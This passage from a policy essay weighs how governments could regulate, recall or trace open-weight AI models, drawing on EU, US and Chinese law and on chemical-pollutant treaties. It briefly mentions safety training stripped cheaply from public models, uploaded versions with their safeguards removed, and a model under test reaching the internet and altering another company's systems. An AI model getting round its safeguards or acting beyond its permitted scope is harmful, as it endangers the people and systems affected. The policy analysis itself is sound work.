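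The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. GLM-5.3's licence is hard to classify because it includes a security review for very large companies, which Z.ai could call a safety measure and a critic could call a commercial restriction on Z.ai's biggest rivals.

Whatever its licence says, a model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties apply to open-source models. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials should usually hear about a large model before its release.

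But the provider does not need the Commission's approval. It can notify the Commission, run its tests, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and publish the weights. In this respect the Act resembles REACH registration more than drug approval.

The rules also cover few derivative models. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant, and they suggest counting it as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 2 70B took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold would be about 2.8 × 10²³. Researchers undid its safety training with $200 of computing. That might buy 100 hours on a leading chip, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is around 1/2,000 of the threshold, so the test would not make them providers.

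The Commission describes this test as indicative and expects few modifications to meet it at present. It could still argue that a modification was significant if it used little compute but had dramatic effects. It may need to make that argument, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score for building exploits through later training alone.

### What a recall could mean

The European Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. This is stronger than the word "request" implies, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Collecting the fine would be harder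 if the developer were foreign and had no assets in Europe.

The Act does not define the recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI *system*, meaning a finished product that may contain a model, as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. If the Commission applied that definition to models, most of it would be useless for published weights. Returning a file does nothing if the sender keeps a copy, and the developer of an open model cannot disable copies that others have downloaded.

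The words "aiming to achieve" suggest that a provider could comply by making a serious effort. It could delete its own uploads, ask other hosts to delete theirs, shut down any service it runs with the model, warn the public and tell known business customers to stop using it. Businesses in the EU would probably obey, since they have reputations to protect and regulators to answer to, but people using the model for crime would not. The recall would therefore end much of the legitimate use but little of the worst misuse. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have survived, which suggests that everyone else could still find the files easily.

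Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to order Hugging Face to remove somebody else's model. The EU's Digital Services Act lets national authorities order hosts to act against illegal content. Whether a recalled model counts as illegal content is untested.

The duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, requesting measures and imposing fines, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

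The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of the rules.

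We will learn little about open weights from that test if it involves only hosted models, because OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model from Europe within hours. But the test has already exposed a problem that also applies to open weights. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. If officials learn of a dangerous open model the same way, they will be too late.

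The Commission has a better chance of acting in time if a developer stages its release. A company that first offers a model to Europeans through a hosted service is already its provider, so the Commission could arguably use Article 93 to request that it hold back the weights. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. An evaluation could easily take longer than the two weeks that Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3. But Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's own commitments binding once a structured dialogue has begun. A binding commitment to keep the weights private until testing is finished would be far more effective than a recall after release.

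### American controls and the exemption for published information

The US government reviews leading models under a formally voluntary programme. It has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models the programme covers, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*). MacCarthy (2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*) reports that the programme apparently excludes open weights, partly because of a campaign by NVIDIA and smaller technology companies.

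MacCarthy objects that a model that would otherwise be reviewed could go unreviewed simply because its developer plans to give it away. During testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently need no review. He is right that this is backwards, at least for models capable enough to cause such incidents.

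MacCarthy also accepts that a review must be backed by a ban. He argues that American law could enforce one because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the law can reach those companies. This is his answer to the usual objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while everyone else downloaded the model from abroad. He compares a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

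The comparison with copyright supports his argument less than he suggests, since pirated films are still easy to find. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses and away from casual misusers. It would do much less to stop a small group that needs only one copy and has its own computers.

The other main federal power is export controls, which restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. Cremean (2026) traces them to the Export Control Reform Act. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an export control. The Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity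 safeguards. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it.

It was doubtful that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counted as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. But the directive worked because Anthropic could cut off access, and the department lifted the directive after the company agreed to further safeguards, as *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports. Neither step would have been possible if the weights had been published. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware.

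American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can obtain without restriction, including files on a public website. This protects scientific publishing, but it also lets a developer take weights outside the rules by publishing them. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out published weights, an omission that *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes as the central weakness of the system. Under that rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to release them to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

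The exclusion is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. The department has long treated published encryption software differently from other published software. A narrower exclusion would let officials require a licence before an American developer uploads the most dangerous models, but it would not cover weights from other countries. Just Security opposes all export controls on open models, arguing that they would be easy to get around and would damage American influence. It favours choosing how to release each model according to its risk, as the draft rule does, but someone still needs the legal authority to make that choice.

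Khawam takes a middle position, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

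Rules on computing power can hinder someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model or train it much further, but they can't do much to stop someone from running a single copy. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 fits into the memory of one expensive workstation, and future models of the same ability will probably need less memory. Chip controls are therefore more useful against large-scale cyberattacks than against one person who wants instructions for making a pathogen.

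Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying on the firms that provide access to models, because they are often better placed to deal with misuse. Relying on providers suits hosted services but does not help once a user has moved a model to private hardware.

Stopping a foreign model from entering the United States would take different powers. In July, according to Uren, the government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List. That list restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company, but it does not forbid them to use what the company publishes. Separate rules, based on a 2019 executive order, let the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using risky technology from foreign adversaries. The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's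 antivirus software.

This power covers use as well as sale, so it might apply to a free model. But it depends on an emergency-powers statute that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A Chinese developer, or an American company that used its model, could argue that weights are exempt too.

### State laws and the next Congress

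California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers open weights because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not deter a large company determined to publish.

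New York came closer, because the legislature's original RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this prohibition with duties much like California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. So the two leading state laws would help a regulator learn of a planned release and would embarrass a developer that ignored its own tests, but neither would let the regulator intervene.

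Congress has not made pre-release review mandatory. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will expire in early January, and the Congress elected in November will have to start again. MacCarthy wants a permanent federal programme to cover both open and closed models. If its drafters copy the voluntary review's apparent exclusion of open models, the programme will omit the only models that nobody can shut down after release.

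### China's draft export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of controlled technologies on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI. These include core techniques for large language models, automatic generation of malicious code and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the highest-ranked models as a particular target.

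The draft treats hosted models and weights almost the opposite way from the American directive. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs without a licence, but installing a model on servers abroad could count as exporting technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas while the government watched transfers of sensitive technology more closely. The Chinese distinction makes more sense than the American one for preventing irreversible releases, because only the transfer of the files is permanent.

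The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so GLM-5.3 is presumably exempt. The first release of its successor is a harder case, because that model is not public until Z.ai uploads it. The commerce ministry said that exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for simpler treatment, including automatic licensing. This implies that some open releases would need a licence, even if officials nearly always granted it.

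Even an automatic licence could matter a great deal, because the government would know about each important release in advance and could later make approval less automatic for the most dangerous models without a new law. The government could also use the licence to keep valuable technology at home for commercial or political reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a restriction was made for those reasons or for safety.

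The consultation closed on 15 November with the catalogue still in draft. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had an interim duty to register transfers of ownership, changes of control and licences for overseas use involving the listed technologies. This duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. An open-source licence permits overseas use, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether it must register before publishing. The exemption for existing public technology also gives developers a reason to publish before the final rules arrive.

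The draft fits a wider pattern in Chinese policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. In its October explanation, the ministry mentioned both national security and the misuse of systems that write malicious software. That leaves room for either a light registration scheme or real restrictions.

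### Whether weights are speech

A US law requiring permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects expression. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections.

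The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could then download it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The court later withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

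Two other appeals courts treated code as speech but left the government more room to regulate it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should take account of what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

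Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because no person writes them and nobody can learn how a model reasons by reading a list of 700 billion numbers. But researchers study weights and publish them so that others can check and extend their work. A court could also decide that people have a right to receive the information a model contains. The most plausible outcome is one like *Corley*, with judges accepting that publishing weights is partly expressive but still allowing a rule aimed at what the model can do.

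Under that approach, the government would have to show that the danger is real, that the rule would reduce it, and that it doesn't restrict much more expression than necessary. Buytaert's question of whether a refusal would achieve anything would then become a legal test. The government would probably lose if it refused to license a model when an equally dangerous one was already public.

The procedure matters as much as the standard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to prevent a screening, to go to court promptly and prove its case. The Court later exempted content-neutral permit schemes from most of these requirements, but those schemes still need clear standards and access to a judge. Since nobody knows which category a rule on weights would fall into, a careful drafter would meet the stricter requirements.

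The draft rule already sets measurable thresholds, limits holds and requires the regulator to justify each renewal of a refusal. The important change would be to make the regulator prove to a judge that the test results justify keeping the weights private, although the developer could still be responsible for producing those results. A missed deadline also could not lead to an indefinite refusal. The "holistic judgment" in Tse and colleagues' framework would be risky as a legal standard because it leaves officials with the kind of discretion that the judges in Bernstein's case disliked.

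Some people would consider these protections too generous. They would argue that if weights are simply a component of a machine, the government can regulate them like any other dangerous product, and that court hearings would only slow it down and expose secret evidence. Many supporters of open release would call the protections too weak, because even a well-designed licence lets officials decide what scientists may share. They want the government to punish misuse instead. That is normally the better choice in a free society, but punishment is a poor remedy for a biological attack, and no penalty can retrieve the weights.

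American courts have occasionally treated the permanence of a release as a reason to block it temporarily. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the company Defense Distributed post files for 3D-printed guns while its lawsuit continued, partly because the files would stay online for good even if the government eventually won. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. Both cases support a short hold on releasing dangerous weights, and the second suggests that the hold should end once a comparable model is public.

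The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and scientific research, but European judges weigh these rights against public safety and have no presumption against prior restraint as strong as the one in US law. EU courts might therefore uphold a licensing rule that US courts would strike down.

### Whom a government can reach

The developer is the best target because only it can prevent the first copy from escaping, but existing EU and US powers over developers mostly concern disclosure or apply after release. To carry out the draft rule, a legislature would need to require developers to notify the regulator before uploading a covered model, and to let the regulator delay the upload for a fixed time, subject to court review. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese companies as giving weights away and selling the technology that goes with them, so a government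 could also put pressure on a foreign developer through those sales.

American law generally shields websites from civil claims over what their users upload, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make hosts liable for a dangerous model. The law should cover only models that a regulator has identified as dangerous, because no host can test millions of uploads for hidden dangers.

| Who | What existing or proposed law can do | What it misses |
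|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU: demand tests, request restrictions and impose fines. US: require reports under state law, and control some transfers before publication. China: require registration, and perhaps a licence under the draft catalogue | Neither the EU nor the US requires approval before an upload. Anonymous and foreign developers are hard to punish |
| Host | EU: national authorities can order the removal of illegal content, if a banned model counts as that. US: Congress could forbid hosting of named models | Private copies, direct file sharing and hosts in other countries |
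| Cloud provider | US: control exports of advanced chips and some remote access to them | People who own suitable hardware, and models small enough to run on ordinary computers |
| Commercial user | EU: regulate products that contain the model. US: possibly prohibit the use of technology from foreign adversaries | Criminals and private individuals, who have no product to inspect |

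## Handling weights that are already public

A law that lets a regulator delay the next upload does nothing about the models people have already downloaded. Chemical regulators faced the same problem because factories had sold PCBs and PFAS for decades before anyone restricted them. Congress left most older chemicals alone in 1976. Since then, treaty members, monitoring laboratories and courts have tried to deal with the chemicals already in circulation, and some of their tools might also help with public weights.

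### The PCB deadlines

When governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001, almost nobody still made PCBs, but power companies and factories owned transformers and capacitors full of them. The treaty's members must make "determined efforts" to take this equipment out of use by 2025 and to manage the waste safely by 2028. Equipment whose fluid is more than 10 percent PCBs comes first, but the duties extend to fluids with more than 0.005 percent.

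Most countries have probably missed the first deadline. In April 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that only 30 percent were on track for the two goals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). In 2022, researchers had found that 42 percent of members did not know how much PCB material they had or where it was. *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination* (Harte, 2024) reports that members had recorded destroying about 333,000 tonnes at home and exporting about 260,000 tonnes for disposal. Together, these equal about 4 percent of the 14 million tonnes of contaminated equipment and oil that countries still had to deal with, according to *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food*.

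The recorded total is too low, because only 88 of 185 members filed a report in the 2022 round. The next reports were due on 31 August 2026, and the Stockholm Convention's *News Features* page shows that only 10 countries had filed by mid-July, though others may have been waiting for the deadline. The treaty's members also had few ways to put pressure on one another. They agreed on a compliance mechanism only in 2023, 19 years after the treaty took effect, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

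The equivalent for models would be a deadline for companies to find and replace any seriously flawed public model they use. A power company can find out which electrical transformers it owns, and inspectors know where to find the company. A hospital or bank could likewise keep a list of the models it runs and the public model each one derives from.

But scrapping a transformer permanently reduces the amount of PCBs that can leak, whereas replacing a model in one hospital protects only that hospital and its patients. Replacement deadlines therefore suit flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a hidden way for outsiders to control it. They do nothing about criminals, who keep no inventory of the models they use. UK AISI points out that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. Deadlines take that benefit away, so a regulator should set them only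 for serious flaws.

### Monitoring what remains

Laboratories working with the treaty's members measure POPs in air, human milk and blood. PCB levels in human milk have fallen steadily and most air measurements are declining, according to Harte, although polar bears and whales may still carry worrying amounts. Since countries have recorded destroying only a small part of the stock, ending production probably contributed more to the improvement than destroying stock did. *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants* warns that such policies mainly stop contamination from getting worse, and that people may be unable to clean it up even over generations.

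For models, the closest equivalent to testing human milk for PCBs is incident reporting, but it is a weaker form of monitoring. A milk sample shows how much PCB a woman has absorbed even if she has never heard of the chemical. An incident report depends on somebody noticing that a model was involved, and an attacker who runs a private copy may leave no sign of it. Decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract attacks, are more like milk samples because they record attacks that nobody would have reported. They can show that attacks are becoming faster or more frequent, but seldom which model the attacker used.

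The EU AI Act makes developers of the largest models report serious incidents, but developers of open models are often the last to learn of them. The duty should also apply to security firms that investigate break-ins, cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest two indirect signals: abuse of comparable hosted models, which developers can observe, and changes in the derivatives people publish.

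### Who pays for cleaning up

The Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports environmental projects in developing countries, has invested about $400 million in PCB work and helped eliminate about 150,000 tonnes, according to GGKP's *Activity Options for Action Plans on the Management and Elimination of PCBs* (2025). That is roughly $2,700 per tonne, although some of the money paid for inventories and laws, and others also contributed. At $1,000 to $5,000 per tonne, destroying 14 million tonnes would cost $14 billion to $70 billion. *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs* (Harte, 2025) notes that owners often have to pay for disposal themselves. However, some equipment no longer has an owner who can pay.

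The United States relies more on the polluters. Its 1980 Superfund law can make companies pay to clean up a contaminated site even if their conduct was legal at the time. Water suppliers also sued the makers of PFAS, largely over firefighting foam that had soaked into groundwater, and won these settlements:

| Company | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3M | $10.5 billion to $12.5 billion, paid by 2036 |
| DuPont, Chemours and Corteva | $1.185 billion |
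| Tyco | $750 million |
| BASF | $316.5 million |

The money helps public water suppliers test for PFAS and install filters, including some that had not found PFAS when the companies settled. It does not compensate people who became ill, or pay for treating private wells or cleaning up rivers and soil. The EPA estimated in 2024 that meeting its new limits would cost suppliers about $1.5 billion a year. At that rate the settlements, worth at most about $14.8 billion, would last about ten years, and the water industry expected much higher costs.

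A clean-up fund for models could not remove weights that are already public, but it could protect people from the harm they might cause, as a water filter protects people from a pollutant that remains in the environment. The fund could pay volunteers who maintain important software to fix flaws, help small hospitals install the fixes, and compensate victims. Charging open developers per download would be unworkable because they earn nothing from each copy. A levy on the revenue of all large AI developers would be easier to collect and would not favour closed models.

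Suing for the money would be harder than it was for the water suppliers. A laboratory can identify PFOS in a well, and only a few companies made it. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't show which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it.

### What hosting platforms can remove and trace

Copies of popular models have survived every attempt to withdraw them, but removal can still reduce casual misuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were easy to find, and another 10 are determined to get it. If a takedown stops 70 percent of the first group and none of the second, the number of people misusing the model falls by 69 percent. That would help a lot if the harm is fake explicit images, but hardly at all if the 10 determined people want to make a weapon.

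Platforms have not used even this limited power widely. CFG reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Some researchers need such versions to study what attackers could do, so a platform could restrict the most capable ones to identified users instead of deleting them all.

A platform has to recognise a model's derivatives before it can remove them. The simplest fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the code completely, so it identifies only exact copies. A second method compares the weights themselves, which works because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Developers can also plant a mark in the weights, or train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question and then check whether a suspected derivative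 gives the same answer.

Tse and colleagues conclude that these methods make anonymous misuse harder, but that people can defeat them with some effort. Comparing weights also fails when someone trains a new model on the original model's answers, because the new model's weights need not resemble the original's.

False alarms are a problem even when nobody is trying to disguise a banned model. Imagine a platform with two million models, of which 1,000 derive from a banned one. A test that detects 99 percent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 990 derivatives and nearly 20,000 unrelated models. Fewer than one in twenty flagged models would be a derivative. The platform should therefore use the test to choose models for closer inspection and let their makers appeal.

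Tracing is probably more useful for warning people than for policing them. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used base model, the platform could alert everyone who has published a derivative, and most of them would have no reason to hide where their model came from. Installing the fix would still be voluntary unless the law required it.

### Duties on cloud providers and commercial users

Tse and colleagues observe that once the developer has lost control of a model, identity checks and monitoring move to the platforms and companies that run it. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models well, so many misusers would have to rent it. A cloud provider could verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power and close accounts after credible reports of abuse.

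Requiring providers to search customers' files for banned models would go too far. The search could miss compressed or altered copies, and hospitals and law firms would lose some of the privacy that led them to run their own models. Providers should instead have to know their large customers and respond to evidence of banned models.

Commercial users can do more, because they control how they run the model. The law could require them to screen requests and answers with a separate safety model, install important corrections and report incidents. Anyone with the weights can turn off this screening, but a bank that wants to obey the law has little reason to.

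### Liability for a model that somebody else changed

It's still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a public model to do harm. The person who stripped the safeguards is the obvious defendant, but may be anonymous or have no money. The original developer is easier to find and usually richer.

The foam cases offer a partial precedent. Airports and fire crews sprayed most of the foam, yet 3M paid because it had made the chemicals. It didn't admit liability, and no court decided whether it was liable for pollution from foam that others sprayed. The fire crews also used the foam as 3M intended, whereas someone who trains a model to help with crime defies the developer's wishes. American courts often excuse a manufacturer when a third party's crime caused the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer who knows how cheaply people can undo a model's safety training would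 have trouble arguing that such a crime was unforeseeable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover models already on the market by then. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, while the original maker generally remains liable for defects present at release. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but courts have yet to decide how that exemption applies to weights.

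The original developer should be liable if it skipped required tests, hid bad results or ignored a serious danger it knew about. If it did everything the law required, the person who modified the model should be liable, and a public fund could compensate victims when that person cannot pay. This would be better than strict liability, which would make the original developer liable even if it was careful. The argument for strict liability is that the developer chose to publish and can best judge the danger. But an open developer cannot raise its price to cover the risk, so it might stop publishing useful models that are very unlikely to hurt anyone.

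After a developer has published a model's weights, liability can still affect what the developer does next. If promptly warning the public about a flaw counts as an admission of fault, the developer has a reason to stay silent, as DuPont did about PFOA. The law should protect developers who give such warnings and penalise those who conceal what they know.

### How far open models trail closed ones

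Unlike chemical regulators, who have rarely had advance notice of the next pollutant, AI regulators have some warning, because open models usually reach a given level of ability some months after the best closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst might manage to work that normally takes more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and another closed model from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with ten runs per model. GLM-5.2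 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

The range is less precise than it looks. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. UK AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not looked for their best settings. It could not predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

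AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's latest open model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* evaluates GLM-5.3 using the cyber version of an index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many tests. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long before an open release a closed model had reached the same score.

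| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |

The December cyber assessment concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. The other estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the gap is shrinking. A low score isn't much reassurance either. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench in July, more than double Kimi K3's score. A month later, GLM-5.3 had closed about half of that score difference, though Z.ai used different settings.

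An ability may also have become much cheaper to use by the time it is public. At advertised prices, one run of UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Attackers who could not afford many attempts with a closed model may be able to afford them with an open one.

### Months for patches, years for vaccines

Several months may be enough to patch a lot of software. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). If the number of unpatched systems kept halving every 43 days, 14 percent would be vulnerable after four months and 3 percent after seven. If defenders first needed 60 days to find the flaws and write the fixes, those shares would rise to about 37 and 8 percent. The real shares are probably higher, because some owners never install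 updates.

Defenders can use this time only if they have access to the best closed models. A developer lengthens the lead by giving software maintainers early access to a new model and shortens it by keeping the model to itself.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 did the same for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Axios quotes a security researcher who saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw was disclosed. The months of notice help defenders find flaws first, but once a fix is public they may have only hours or days to install it. Automatic updates and faster release of finished fixes would help most.

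Organisations that adapt slowly remain exposed either way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the critic Papadatos, who points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes, and work on them usually starts later. A software maintainer can use a closed model to find a flaw before any attacker does, but vaccine developers cannot target a new virus until they know what it is. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines extraordinarily quickly, that December. A year later, only a little over half the world's population had received a dose, and fewer than one person in ten in the poorest countries. In July, Anthropic's chief executive called biological defence a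 "multi-year operational task in the best case".

Even a lag of two years would not solve this, because it would end before anyone knew which virus to prepare for. Governments can use the time for defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air, sewage monitoring and stricter screening of DNA orders, which CFG recommends. Most of these also take years to introduce widely. The lag in biology may also be shorter, since gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on one biology test. UK AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields.

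This difference should affect decisions about release. When a closed model first shows a dangerous cyber ability, the regulator could give software makers and operators of important systems a repair schedule based on the shortest credible lag. When the danger is biological, the regulator should assume that defences will not be ready in time and rely much more on preventing the release.

### Whether obsolescence works as decay

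As people move on to better models, they use old ones less, somewhat as a pollutant declines through decay. But old weights can stay in use for a long time. In 2025 Hugging Face still recorded tens of millions of downloads a month for BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and millions for GPT-2. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, and both models are harmless by current standards, so the figures don't show how long the danger from a harmful model lasts. The surviving copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is better evidence that people keep using models with a known record of misuse.

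Even when a model falls out of use, the ability it provided usually becomes easier to get. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with the best models within a year.

An old model becomes less dangerous mainly when the world around it changes. If software makers fix the flaws that GLM-5.2 can find, the model becomes less useful to attackers, even though its weights stay the same. This decline is the closest thing public weights have to a half-life, and its length depends on how fast defenders work. In biology it could be very long, because people remain vulnerable to a virus even after the model that helped someone make it is out of date.

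## Agreeing rules between countries

Defenders' time to prepare ends when the first developer anywhere in the world publishes a dangerous model. A government that delays its own developers therefore gains time only if developers elsewhere also hold back. Chemical regulators faced a slower version of this problem, because wind and water carried DDT and PCBs into countries that had banned them. Governments responded with two treaties that work quite differently, and the Montreal Protocol has been the more successful.

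### How governments add a chemical to the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention has three lists. Members must stop making and using the chemicals in Annex A, such as PCBs, and must restrict those in Annex B, such as DDT. Annex C covers pollutants that form by accident, such as dioxins from burning waste, and members must reduce their release. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), sets out the procedure for adding a chemical:

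1. A member proposes the chemical and submits evidence on the screening criteria in Annex D.
2. A review committee of government-designated experts checks the evidence against those criteria.
3. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
4. The committee studies the options for control, including their social and economic effects, and makes a recommendation.
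5. The members decide at their conference whether to list the chemical and on what terms.

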